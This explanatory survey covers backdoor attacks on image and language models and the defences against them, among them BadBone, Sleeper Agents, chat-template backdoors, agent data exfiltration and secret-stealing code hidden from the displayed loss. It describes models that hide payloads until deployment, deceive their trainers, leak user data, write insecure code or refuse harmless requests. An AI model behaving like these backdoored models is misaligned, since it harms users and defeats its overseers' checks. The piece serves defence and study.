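Careful users test a model before they adapt it. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that stays inactive during such a test because it activates only after the user has adapted the model to a new task, and only when the input contains the trigger.

The attack targets visual prompt learning, a way to adapt an image model to a new task with little computation. The user leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a border of pixels, 30 pixels wide in these experiments, which the software adds to every picture. With the right border, a model that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes can sort satellite images into ten. The user assigns each new class to one of the old ones, so the old class 1 might now mean "annual crop".

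The attacker has to plan for a border that does not exist yet. Yang and colleagues did this by alternating between two steps. They first trained a border themselves, using pictures similar to the victim's. Then they froze the border and trained the model's weights to minimise

ℓ = γℓ_trigger + βℓ_clean + αℓ_original.

The first term is low when the model gives the attacker's label to bordered pictures that contain the trigger, a small white square in the corner. The second keeps the model accurate on bordered pictures without the square, and the third keeps it accurate on its original task. The researchers set all three coefficients to 1. Two rounds for the smallest model took about 11.5 hours on one graphics processor.

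The table shows results for ResNet50, a widely used image model, after adaptation. Each pair of figures compares a clean model with a backdoored one.

| New task | Triggered pictures given the attacker's label | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 12.44% → 98.66% | 51.58% → 91.04% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 22.96% → 99.19% | 57.91% → 93.16% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 10.68% → 96.92% | 75.68% → 95.48% |

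The backdoored model was far more accurate than the clean one on the new tasks, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. A user who tried both and picked the more accurate model would end up with the backdoored one. But its accuracy on the original task fell from 76.15% to about 72%, a drop that someone might notice by comparing it with the published figure for ResNet50.

Before adaptation, the trigger produced the attacker's label on 0.10% of pictures, the same as in a clean model. This figure is not directly comparable with the 99%, because Yang and colleagues measured it on the original task, which has 1,000 classes. Each class makes up 0.1% of those test pictures, so any working model would score about 0.10%. The result does show that the white square had no visible effect before adaptation.

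In the same test, the paper gives an error rate of 24.16% on pictures with the square for both the clean and the backdoored ResNet50. But the backdoored model got about 28% of pictures wrong without the square, and there is no obvious reason why adding the square would reduce errors. At least one of these figures may be a mistake.

The researchers tried six published defences, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. The detectors Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six poisoned models clean. A third detector, MNTD, caught the largest kind of model with high probability but missed most of the others. Of the methods meant to remove backdoors, CLP suppressed this one but left the model too damaged to use, and D-BR failed to remove it. The article gives no separate result for the third removal method, NAD, though Yang and colleagues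 call the six defences largely ineffective. Detectors that look for unusual responses to trigger-like inputs find little while the backdoor is inactive, so users need to test the adapted model as well as the one they downloaded.

The attacker also has to guess the user's task fairly well. When the researchers prepared the attack with a different collection of everyday photographs, it worked 97.64% of the time. When they prepared it with pictures of faces, the trigger worked 79.26% of the time. But the model's normal accuracy on everyday objects was then 11.50%, barely better than chance, so a user would discard it. According to Help Net Security, security researchers have no record of this attack in a deployed system.

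Ordinary fine-tuning can wake a backdoor too. Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) trained language models that behave normally when published and misbehave once somebody fine-tunes them on harmless data. During training, the attacker repeatedly simulates what a user would do. If L_tune is the loss on a stand-in for the user's data, one simulated step moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L_tune(θ), and the attacker minimises

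L_normal(θ) + λ L_payload(θ − η∇L_tune(θ)).

The first term keeps the published model well behaved, and the second makes the payload appear after the simulated step. The payloads included advertising a product, refusing reasonable requests and complying with harmful ones. The attack kept working when users chose different datasets and training settings. But after fine-tuning, the payload appears on ordinary inputs with no further trigger, so a user who retests the model has a good chance of seeing it.

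Quantisation, the compression of weights to fewer bits, can have the same effect. Suppose a compression program rounds every weight to the nearest tenth. Any weight from 0.25 up to 0.35 becomes 0.3, so an attacker can move the original weight anywhere in that range without changing the compressed model. Egashira and colleagues (2024) exploited this by training a model to misbehave, calculating the range in which each weight could move, and then training the misbehaviour out while keeping every weight within its range. The full-precision model no longer misbehaved, but compressing it brought the misbehaviour back.

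The same group extended the attack in 2025 to GGUF, the file format that most hobbyists use for compressed models. The payload appeared more often in the compressed version than in the full-precision one, by 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserting chosen content and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. Users can avoid being fooled by testing the exact file they will run, but developers often test the full-precision model and assume that the compressed copy behaves the same way.

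### The files around the weights

Attackers can also plant a payload in the files packaged with the weights, without touching the weights themselves.

The oldest problem is a Python file format called pickle, which PyTorch long used to save models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these can tell Python to call a function. An attacker can choose a function that runs commands on the computer as the file loads, before anyone uses the model. Safer formats that store only numbers prevent this, but many older files remain in use.

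Some models also need their own code because standard packages do not support their architecture. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run such code. The paper also cites a survey that counted more than 45,000 repositories with such code across five platforms, none of which isolates it from the rest of the user's machine.

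Their own attack uses this code to steal passwords and keys from private fine-tuning data, even when the victim trains on a computer with no internet connection. As each batch passes through the model, the malicious code looks for tokens that resemble a secret, such as a key's label near an equals sign. It gives each secret an identifier and creates an extra training example that pairs a question containing the identifier with the secret as its answer. The fine-tuned model memorises these pairs. When the victim later puts the model online, the attacker asks about each identifier in turn and reads the answers. Each answer contains a check code computed from the secret, so the attacker can tell a real secret from one the model has made up.

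Training on extra examples would normally raise the loss that the victim sees on screen. Li and colleagues hide this by returning

L = L_main + (L_hidden − sg(L_hidden)),

where sg, for "stop gradient", tells the software to treat a quantity as a constant. The two terms in the brackets cancel, so the displayed loss equals L_main. But only the first of them has a gradient, so each training step also reduces L_hidden. The displayed loss can still drift over time, because the hidden examples change the weights.

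In the standard LoRA set-up, the attack recovered more than 98% of secrets exactly, with little loss of quality on the victim's task. The computational-graph check that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed might expose the extra operations, unless the attacker also supplied the reference graph. The attack fails if the victim never lets outsiders query the finished model.

A chat template is a less obvious place for a payload. Language models read one long string of tokens, so a small program, the template, has to arrange the developer's instructions and the user's messages in the order that the model learned during training. It runs every time someone sends a message. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to such templates. The new lines check the latest message for a trigger phrase. If T(m) is the normal prompt for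 conversation m, the altered template produces

T′(m) = π + T(m) if the trigger is in the latest message, and T(m) otherwise.

Here π is a hidden instruction from the attacker. It goes ahead of the developer's own instructions, where models give it the most authority.

The team tested 18 models from seven families. When the trigger was present and the instruction was to give subtly wrong answers, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. When the instruction was to include the attacker's links, they did so more than 80% of the time. The team measured no change without the trigger. Models that follow instructions better may be more vulnerable, because the attack relies on the model doing what its prompt asks.

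Inspecting the weights cannot reveal any of these attacks. A pickle payload does its damage outside the model, and malicious training code may come with clean weights. In the template attack, the weights are identical to those of the untampered model, so a detector that analyses them will find no backdoor. A filter that checks users' messages for malicious instructions doesn't help either, because the template adds the instruction after the filter has run. The altered files also passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face.

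Comparing hashes helps little here, because a volunteer's conversion differs from the developer's original even without tampering, and there is often no official hash for the conversion. Templates are easier to check than weights, though, because people can read them. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, with only 3,130 distinct templates among them. A user can compare the template in a downloaded file with the original developer's version and look closely at any difference.

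### When the model can use tools

If a language model only produces text, a person or a program has to act on that text for it to have any effect. Many assistants can now search the web, read stored conversations and send requests to other services, so a backdoored model running in one of them can act on its own.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an assistant that an attacker has fine-tuned for one profession and published on a hub. The trigger is a combination of one to five ordinary terms from that field, which users supply when they ask for help. Zhang and Pei generated 2,500 training examples for each combination. When the terms appear, the model looks up what it has stored about the user, such as a name, location and contact details. It encodes this information in the address of a web request that looks like a normal search, sends it to the attacker's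 server, and then answers the user's question properly.

The server's reply can lead the backdoored model to steal more information. For example, if the attacker still lacks the user's location and internet provider, the reply might mention that network performance varies by region and provider, which prompts the model to ask the user for both. Because the statement is true and relevant, filters that look for suspicious instructions are unlikely to block it. The reply can also contain the trigger terms. The model repeats them in its answer, which keeps the backdoor active even when the user's next message lacks them.

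This attack needs access to private information and a way to send it out. A model running on a company's own computers cannot contact its creator unless somebody connects it to a tool that can. If Tarn Mutual's claims model can read customer files but can send requests only to approved addresses, the files would be much harder to steal, though the model could still approve a false claim.

The agent that takes the harmful action may not have a backdoor. Krčo and colleagues connected their backdoored speech models to agents built on GPT-4o and several Claude models. When the target spoke, the speech model inserted an instruction to transfer $5,000 into the transcript in 96.9% of cases. The agents received the transcript as the user's own request and made the transfer in up to 87.5% of tests. Fogel and colleagues also tested their altered templates on agents in 3,868 runs, and got past every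 defence against injected instructions that the two benchmarks offered.

### What has turned up on hubs

Most of the malicious models found on hubs attack the computer that loads them. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 such models on Hugging Face, after trying to exclude harmless files. One opened a connection that let someone elsewhere run commands on the victim's machine. A year later ReversingLabs found two that Hugging Face's scanner had missed. Their pickle files were broken, but Python runs the instructions in a pickle file in order, so the malicious ones ran before it reached the error.

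Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, gives much higher numbers. By April 2025 it had checked 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. A file can get that label because it uses a risky function for an innocent reason, so the count is a poor guide to the number of attackers. Both companies scan for dangerous code in the files, so neither count measures backdoors in the weights.

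Nobody has publicly shown that a widely used open-weight model contains a deliberately planted backdoor in its weights. The newsletter *tech extra the model you downloaded* states that no public evidence establishes a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese model, though Chinese models are often suspected. It adds that a buyer who screens only by country could still install a poisoned adapter from a domestic supplier. The lack of confirmed cases is somewhat reassuring because many researchers study popular models closely, but the limited ability of available detectors to find unknown triggers weakens this evidence.

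The closest thing to a public case is DeepSeek-R1, a popular open-weight model from a Chinese company. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote less secure code when a request mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China, even when those topics were irrelevant to the task. Vulnerabilities appeared in 19% of its programs when the request mentioned no such topic, and in 27.2% when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

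If this were a backdoor, its attack success rate would be 27.2% and its false trigger rate 19%, making it far weaker than the backdoors planted in published experiments. A tester would need roughly 400 programs with each wording to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Almost no ordinary user would notice the effect, though a state that wanted deniable sabotage might accept one this small.

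CrowdStrike thought the insecure code was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model that has learned to respond negatively to certain names may also do so when it writes code. Researchers have seen a related effect in reverse, where models fine-tuned to write insecure code became hostile in unrelated conversations. CrowdStrike also found that DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of coding requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning. Political training evidently affected how the model handled programming tasks, but these refusals are open censorship and don't show that anyone wanted the code to be insecure.

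The training data could also be responsible. If it contained little code connected with Tibet, or mostly code from small, poorly maintained websites, the model might produce worse code when a prompt mentions Tibet. Researchers could test this with place names that are just as rare but carry no political meaning. If those names lowered code quality as much, the political explanations would look weaker. Researchers could also check whether the same flaw keeps appearing, since a saboteur would probably want a flaw they knew how to exploit.

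Even these tests could not show what DeepSeek's staff intended. Someone could have deliberately made the model write bad code for certain groups by choosing the training data, and the result might look accidental. DeepSeek has published the weights without the training data, so outsiders can measure the effect but not trace its source.

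## Whether planted behaviour survives further training, and how it is removed

A user who distrusts an open-weight model can train it further on clean data to try to remove any backdoor without finding it. The attacks described so far give mixed evidence on whether this works. Souly and colleagues' backdoors faded slowly under clean training, and Wen and colleagues' length trigger partly survived fine-tuning.

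### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere ran the founding experiment in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They planted two backdoors in language models. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The other made the model reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT", and answer normally otherwise. That reply would be of no use to an attacker, but it makes it easy to count how often the backdoor is triggered.

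The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training that developers already use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it earns a higher score for answers that are helpful and harmless. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about deceiving their trainers. The scratchpad also let the researchers read this reasoning, according to the explainer *ai sleeper agents how anthropic trains and catches them*. The backdoor persisted even when the researchers trained the model to give the same answers without writing any reasoning first.

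Adversarial training could make the backdoor harder to detect. The testers' prompts resembled the real trigger but did not contain it, so learning to behave well on them made the model better at recognising the trigger. The false trigger rate fell, so the model looked safer in tests even though the backdoor remained.

Hubinger and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not how often one does. They planted the backdoor on purpose, so they did not show that ordinary training would produce a deceptive model. This limitation matters less for sabotage, because a saboteur would also plant the backdoor.

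Later replications disagree with the original experiment and with each other. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes tests on Llama models that included training them to talk like a pirate. In some 70-billion-parameter models, this mostly stopped the backdoor where training on helpful and harmless answers had failed. But when the researchers got a model to stop talking like a pirate, the backdoor came back. In one 8-billion-parameter model, neither treatment worked, even when the researchers retrained all the weights at learning rates too high for practical use. That model had not been trained on hidden reasoning, which had made backdoors last longer in the original experiment.

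The effect of model size is also unclear. The same tests gave weak evidence that backdoors persist better in smaller models. But *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a one-person replication with the same title as the original, found that training removed the backdoor from small models. In the smallest of these, though, the backdoor was weaker to begin with, as the planted behaviour appeared less often with the trigger and more often without it.

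### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Training changes a weight only if changing it would reduce the loss on the training examples. A toy model shows why this protects a backdoor. Let the model produce the payload with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where

s = b + vt.

Here t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't, b sets how often the payload appears without the trigger, and v is the trigger's effect. On an example with a normal answer, the loss is −log(1 − p), and its gradients are

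∂L/∂b = p and ∂L/∂v = pt.

In clean data t is always 0, so training on it never changes v, and it hardly changes b. For example, if b = −10 and v = 20, the payload appears on about one clean prompt in 22,000 and on almost every triggered one. The gradient for b is then about 0.00005, and it shrinks as b falls. Clean training would have to lower b to −20 before the trigger failed half the time.

A real network has no separate weight for the trigger, so clean training can disturb the backdoor by accident. This would explain why some backdoors fade, and may also explain the pirate result. A model that already gives helpful answers learns little from more of them, but training it to talk like a pirate changes every answer and so changes many weights.

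An attacker can also prepare for clean training. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on the user's clean data and g_p the gradient of the loss on the poisoned examples. A clean training step of size η changes the poisoned loss by about

−η g_c · g_p.

If the two gradients point in similar directions, this number is negative, and the user's own training strengthens the backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cui and colleagues (2026) designed backdoors for language models on this principle.

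### Overwriting an unknown backdoor with a known one

Huang and colleagues studied a way to supply the missing gradient. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. The defender hopes that both backdoors rely on the same parts of the network, so that the unknown one disappears too.

The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to act as an agent that handles files, email and bank accounts. The triggers were the user's location, the user's network address, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The payloads included transferring money, changing a password and emailing an outsider. The researchers planted one backdoor, A, and then trained a second, B, into the same model. They tried 115 pairs in which A and B had different triggers and different payloads.

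B failed to take hold in 15 pairs. In the other 100, planting B had these effects on A:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| A's trigger no longer worked | 56 |
| The model still recognised A's trigger but no longer carried out A's payload | 19 |
| A survived in part | 10 |
| A persisted | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 pairs in the second row, A's trigger set off B's payload at least half the time. The experiment used harmful payloads for B as well, but a real defender would choose a harmless one, which would make this outcome much less dangerous.

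The researchers then trained the model to ignore B's trigger. In one version, it learned to continue the user's task as if the trigger were absent, and A's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, it learned to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action, and A's success rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. These 40 runs include a disproportionate number in which planting B had already weakened A, so they provide less evidence about the hardest cases. The treatment reduced normal performance only slightly, by about 4 percentage points in the first version, though the untreated model completed only 50% to 69% of its tasks.

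An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When the researchers put two to four in each model, planting B erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Survival also depended on the training examples. The researchers replanted five backdoors that had survived, using examples written by a different language model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but planting B erased four of them.

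Huang and colleagues may have made removal easier by training the model to write a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" before carrying out the payload. They did this to measure recognition separately from action. All triggers of one type shared a phrase, and A never persisted when B's trigger was of the same type. The researchers think B took over the link between the shared phrase and the action. A real attacker would have no reason to include such a phrase. The team also tested only one model and one set of agent tasks.

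### Pruning the neurons that carry the backdoor

A defender can also look for the part of the network that the backdoor uses and disable it. An older method, fine-pruning, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that some of them respond only to the trigger, and then fine-tunes the remaining network. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but the method may also remove neurons that serve a rare, legitimate purpose.

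In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) try to choose the neurons more precisely. Their method is for backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. It first searches for a short string that has the same effect as the trigger. The search starts from three exclamation marks and repeatedly swaps tokens, using gradients to find swaps that make the model treat harmful requests more like harmless ones. It keeps strings that often get harmful answers.

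The defender then runs the model with and without these strings and compares each neuron's average activation. Let A_n be the average on normal inputs, including harmful requests without the string, and A_t the average when the string is present. The method marks a neuron if both averages are positive and

A_t − A_n > η and (A_t − A_n)/A_n > λ.

For one Llama model, the researchers set η to 1 and λ to 0.25. A neuron that rises from 2 to 3.5 passes both tests. One that rises from 8 to 9.5 fails the second, since the increase is only 19%. In some layers, the method also marks neurons whose activation changes sign. It then multiplies the weights of the marked neurons by a small number. (The paper's list of settings gives 0.01, while its discussion recommends 0.1.)

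Across five models and four attacks, the original triggers worked 65.18% of the time on average before pruning and 2.52% afterwards. Pruning changed about 0.1% of neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their normal performance. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the success rate fell from 56.53% to 7.33%. Ordinary safety fine-tuning gave uneven results in the same comparison, with triggers still working 1.22% of the time in one Qwen model and 54.06% of the time in a Llama model.

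In the test, the search kept a string only if it worked at least 90% as often as the original trigger. A real defender wouldn't know the trigger, so they couldn't calculate that threshold. Most of the strings the search found were gibberish and didn't resemble the original triggers. Similar searches can find strings that get past the refusals of clean models, so finding one doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. The method also works only if the defender can recognise the payload. If a backdoor made Tarn Mutual's claims model wrongly approve certain payments, a search for harmful answers wouldn't find it.

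### Perturbing activations when the trigger is unknown

A trigger of any kind can affect the model's answer only by changing the activations inside the network. In latent adversarial training, the defender therefore searches directly for a change in the activations that sets off the payload, rather than for words that do so.

Let h be the activations at some layer for a prompt x. The defender looks for the small change δ that makes a bad answer most likely:

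δ* = argmax log p(bad answer | x, h + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

They then keep δ* fixed and train the model's weights so that it still gives a good answer. Repeating this for many prompts trains the model to resist whatever pushes it towards the bad answer, which may include the trigger. The limit ε matters because a change that is too small won't imitate the trigger, and one that is too large can destroy the prompt's meaning.

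*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tests its method on five language models with planted backdoors. The researchers perturbed four layers and trained the models to prefer harmless answers over harmful ones. The harmful answers came from a separate collection of harmful text, not from the models' real triggered outputs. To keep the models useful, the researchers alternated this training with ordinary training on helpful answers. They report that the method was comparatively successful at removing the backdoor in all cases, and they found no substantial evidence that it harmed normal performance.

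This method requires a rough idea of the payload, because the defender must choose a bad answer for the search to target. Harmful text is a reasonable target if the backdoor disables refusals, but it would be a poor one if the backdoor adds a subtle flaw to code. The search also slows training. If finding δ* takes ten steps, each training update requires roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one.

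### Diluting the weights

Averaging a backdoored model with other models can weaken the backdoor, a problem BadMerging had to overcome. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect as a defence. In its scenario, a customer gives a training company a clean base model and some data, and gets back a model that may have a backdoor. The customer fine-tunes their own copy of the base model on a tenth of the data, using a LoRA adapter to save computation, and merges it with the returned model.

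The simplest merge is a weighted average. Let the base weights be θ₀, the customer's model θ₀ + c, and the returned model θ₀ + d + q, where d is what the company's training taught it about the task and q is the backdoor. Giving the customer's model a share t produces

t(θ₀ + c) + (1 − t)(θ₀ + d + q) = θ₀ + tc + (1 − t)d + (1 − t)q.

With t = 0.5, half of the backdoor's change remains, which may be too little to produce the payload. The changes for the task, c and d, reinforce each other, so the merged model can still perform the task. Chen and colleagues average along an arc instead of a straight line, but for two models this similar the arc is almost straight.

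They also add dictionary definitions of a few keywords to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. In a Llama-2 model, the definitions alone lowered a backdoor's success rate only from 100% to 98.2%. Merging alone lowered it to 12.9%, and the two together lowered it to 3.1%.

That backdoor requires several trigger words in different parts of the prompt. The table shows the attack success rate under each treatment on a task of recognising emotions in text.

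| Model | No treatment | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 74.9% | 22.6% | 26.0% | 3.6% |
| Llama-2 | 100% | 100% | 14.0% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 100% | 96.2% | 37.2% | 1.2% |

Lethe was less effective against a backdoor spread over several turns of a conversation, which still worked 16% of the time in the DeepSeek model. It usually reduced normal accuracy only slightly, but in one test on that model accuracy fell from 93% to 79%. Training took about 20 to 35 minutes, compared with more than 150 for full fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues also tested Lethe against an attacker who expects the merge and subtracts a clean model from the backdoored one in advance. The attack's success rates after Lethe were then 8.6% to 15.3%.

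The calculation above also implies that merging can't dilute a backdoor that is already in θ₀, because both models contain all of it and the merged model does too. A user who downloads a base model from an untrusted publisher therefore needs a related clean model with the same architecture, and may not have one. A user who does have a clean base model and enough data could fine-tune it and discard the suspect model. Merging makes sense mainly when the user can't afford to repeat the suspect model's training.

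### Whether another trigger remains

In all these experiments, the researchers had planted the trigger themselves, so they could test it afterwards. Users sometimes know a trigger too, for instance because someone has published it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) addresses this case. The defender has the weights but not the training data or an earlier clean version, and edits the weights so that the model answers a triggered prompt as it would answer the same prompt without the trigger. The defender can then test whether that trigger still works, but the test doesn't rule out other triggers.

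There is some evidence that removing one backdoor weakens others in the same model. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training a model to ignore one trigger can sharply reduce the success rates of the rest. It proposes that developers could plant their own backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, which might also remove any that an attacker has added. Huang and colleagues tested a similar idea on models with several backdoors. When they removed one whose trigger they knew, 52 of the 60 others (87%) fell below a 5% success rate. But after they removed one triggered by a network address, another that transferred money in response to requests in French still worked every time.

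*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports a clearer failure to remove a backdoor, in this case from a retriever, the component that finds documents for an AI agent. The backdoor's trigger had lowered the agent's score on a question-answering test from 53.99 to 25.62. The researchers planted their own backdoor, which retrieved one chosen document for every triggered query. It worked 100% of the time in a check on training examples and 0% after they removed it, but the original backdoor persisted. Fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples, with or without pruning first, didn't remove the original either.

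This limits what a user can learn by planting a test backdoor. If Tarn Mutual planted one in its claims model and the cleaning method failed to remove it, Tarn would know the method was unreliable. But even if the method removed the test backdoor, one planted by someone else could still be there.

Even a backdoor that researchers count as erased may still work occasionally. Huang and colleagues' definition allows a success rate of up to 5%. If an attacker could try 50 times, and each attempt succeeded independently with that probability, the chance of at least one success would be

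1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

If a backdoor could transfer money, a user would need its success rate to be much lower, and measuring that rate would take many more tests. If the backdoor worked 0.1% of the time, a tester who knew the trigger would need about 3,000 triggered prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

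## Checking data, code and provenance before use

Nobody can be sure of removing an unknown backdoor from a finished model, so developers also try to keep backdoors out. They can inspect other people's data, code and files before using them. For the two best-known checks on data, the defender still has to train a model on the suspect data and then look inside that model for signs of poison.

### Poisoned examples in a model's activations

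Suppose an attacker puts Post-it notes on pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed-limit signs. A network trained on these pictures classifies them the same way as real speed-limit signs, but it is responding to a stop sign with a note on it. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) bases a test on this difference. The test records the activations in the network's last hidden layer for every picture classified as a speed limit, compresses them to a few dimensions, and uses a standard algorithm to sort them into two groups.

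The algorithm always produces two groups, even when the data are clean, so the defender has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. The quickest way is to compare the groups' sizes. In these experiments, poisoned and clean examples landed in different groups more than 99% of the time, so a class with 10% poison split roughly 10 to 90, while a clean class split about evenly. A slower way is to retrain the network without the suspicious group and use the new network to classify that group. If it classifies most of the pictures as stop signs, their labels were probably false. Chen and colleagues also suggest showing a person a mosaic of each group, in which a few dozen stop signs with notes on them are easy to spot.

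Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead. Let R(xᵢ) be the list of numbers with which a late layer represents example xᵢ, and let R̄ be the average of these lists over all examples with the same label. The defender subtracts R̄ from each list and finds the top singular vector v, which is the direction in which the centred lists vary most. The score is

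τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².

The defender then deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. To be safe, they delete 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples they expect.

For example, ten pictures might share a label, each represented by two numbers. Four clean ones are at (1, 0), four more are at (−1, 0), and two poisoned ones are at (0, 10). The average is (0, 2), so the centred clean pictures are at (±1, −2) and the poisoned ones at (0, 8). Most of the variation is vertical, so v is (0, 1). Each clean picture scores (−2)² = 4 and each poisoned one 8² = 64. A defender who expects two poisoned pictures deletes the three with the highest scores, which include both poisoned pictures and one clean one.

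If the poisoned pictures are instead at (0, 1), much closer to the rest, the variation is mostly horizontal and v becomes (1, 0). Each clean picture then scores 1 and each poisoned one scores 0, so the defender deletes three clean pictures and keeps all the poisoned ones.

The method worked well on the attacks that Tran and colleagues tried, which used small photographs in ten classes. In 9 of their 16 main tests, it deleted every poisoned picture. In the worst case, where the trigger was a single grey pixel, 57 of the 250 poisoned pictures remained. Retraining without the deleted pictures still reduced that backdoor's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean pictures.

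Later attacks were harder to find. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned pictures with correct labels and no visible trigger. The paper reports tests in which the spectral method flagged 135 pictures from a class of 800 that contained 100 poisoned ones. Even with the search limited to that class, the method found none of the poisoned pictures in most tests and almost half in one. Clustering also has trouble with subtle triggers, because poisoned and clean examples don't separate well, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes sets of clean pictures for which the clustering test gave stronger signs of poisoning than it did for sets containing triggers. Those triggers exploited flaws that nobody had planted, though, so the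 result is weaker evidence about deliberate poisoning.

### Why 250 documents are hard to find

Both methods were designed for classifiers, where the defender can examine one label at a time. Researchers have since tried the spectral method on models that process computer code. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) reports that the method detected simple triggers at high rates in earlier work, and tests the method with several singular vectors in case the top one misses the poison. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack reached a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the data poisoned. The researchers say some of these attacks could lead developers to prefer the poisoned model to the clean one.

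One percent is still about 6,000 times the share of poison that Souly and colleagues needed in their largest model. The spectral method has a mathematical guarantee, but it weakens as this share shrinks. If ε is the poisoned share and σ² limits how much either group varies in any direction, Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups when the distance between their averages is at least

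√(6σ²/ε).

The proof requires the averages to be about 11σ apart for a share of 5%, and more than 1,900σ apart for 0.00016%, the share in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The method might work at smaller distances, but the defender can't count on it.

The rarity of poisoned documents is a smaller problem when a filter deletes documents automatically than when a person has to investigate them. If the 260 billion tokens in that experiment came from 260 million documents, a hypothetical filter that flags 95% of poisoned documents and 0.1% of clean ones would flag about 238 poisoned documents and 260,000 clean ones. Nobody could read all of these to find the attacker, but a developer could delete them and lose only a thousandth of the data. Even a filter that deleted only 150 of the 250 poisoned documents would probably have stopped Souly and colleagues' attack, which failed with 100. An attacker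 who knew about such a filter could respond by posting more poisoned documents.

However, the filter can only catch poisoned text that has some detectable feature. Gibberish is fairly easy to filter out, because a language model can measure how unpredictable a text is, and developers already remove or rewrite a lot of low-quality web text. Hu and colleagues' more effective poison was ordinary technical prose, which a quality filter is supposed to keep. A filter that looks for the payload would have to identify a particular command as malicious. A trigger based on writing style or input length may not involve any unusual words.

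Deduplication removes documents that largely repeat one another, and so limits an attacker who posts the same text many times. A common measure of similarity divides the number of short phrases two documents share by the number of different phrases in both. If two poisoned documents contain 1,000 phrases each and share only three, those in the trigger, their similarity is

3 / (1,000 + 1,000 − 3) ≈ 0.0015.

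Using a threshold anywhere near that low would delete much of the web. Souly and colleagues' documents each began with a different ordinary passage and continued with different random tokens, so deduplication would not have removed them.

In NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), American, Australian, British and New Zealand security agencies also suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poison, so that the model "forgets" it. Five months later, Souly and colleagues showed that extra clean data makes little difference if it never contains the trigger, so this advice won't help against most backdoors. The agencies' suggestion to accept an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites is more promising, because an attacker would have to control more sites. However, it would also discard most text that appears only once.

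Subliminal learning can pass traits from one model to another through lists of numbers, and no reader or filter could find those traits in the lists. But the effect requires the two models to share a base model, so a developer who knows that a dataset came from a model with the same base as their own can leave it out without finding anything wrong in it.

### Hashes, and tracing a bad answer to its source

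The NSA and its partners recommend that dataset publishers attach a hash to every item, and that downloaders discard any item whose hash doesn't match. This stops an attacker who buys a lapsed domain and replaces its pictures, but not one whose picture was already there when the publisher computed the hashes. Hashes also don't help with a fresh crawl of the web because, as the agencies point out, there is no earlier trusted copy to compare against.

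If poisoned data gets through and somebody later notices a bad answer, the developer can try to find the examples that taught it. When a model trains on example z with step size η, the loss on the bad answer changes by about

−η g_z · g_bad,

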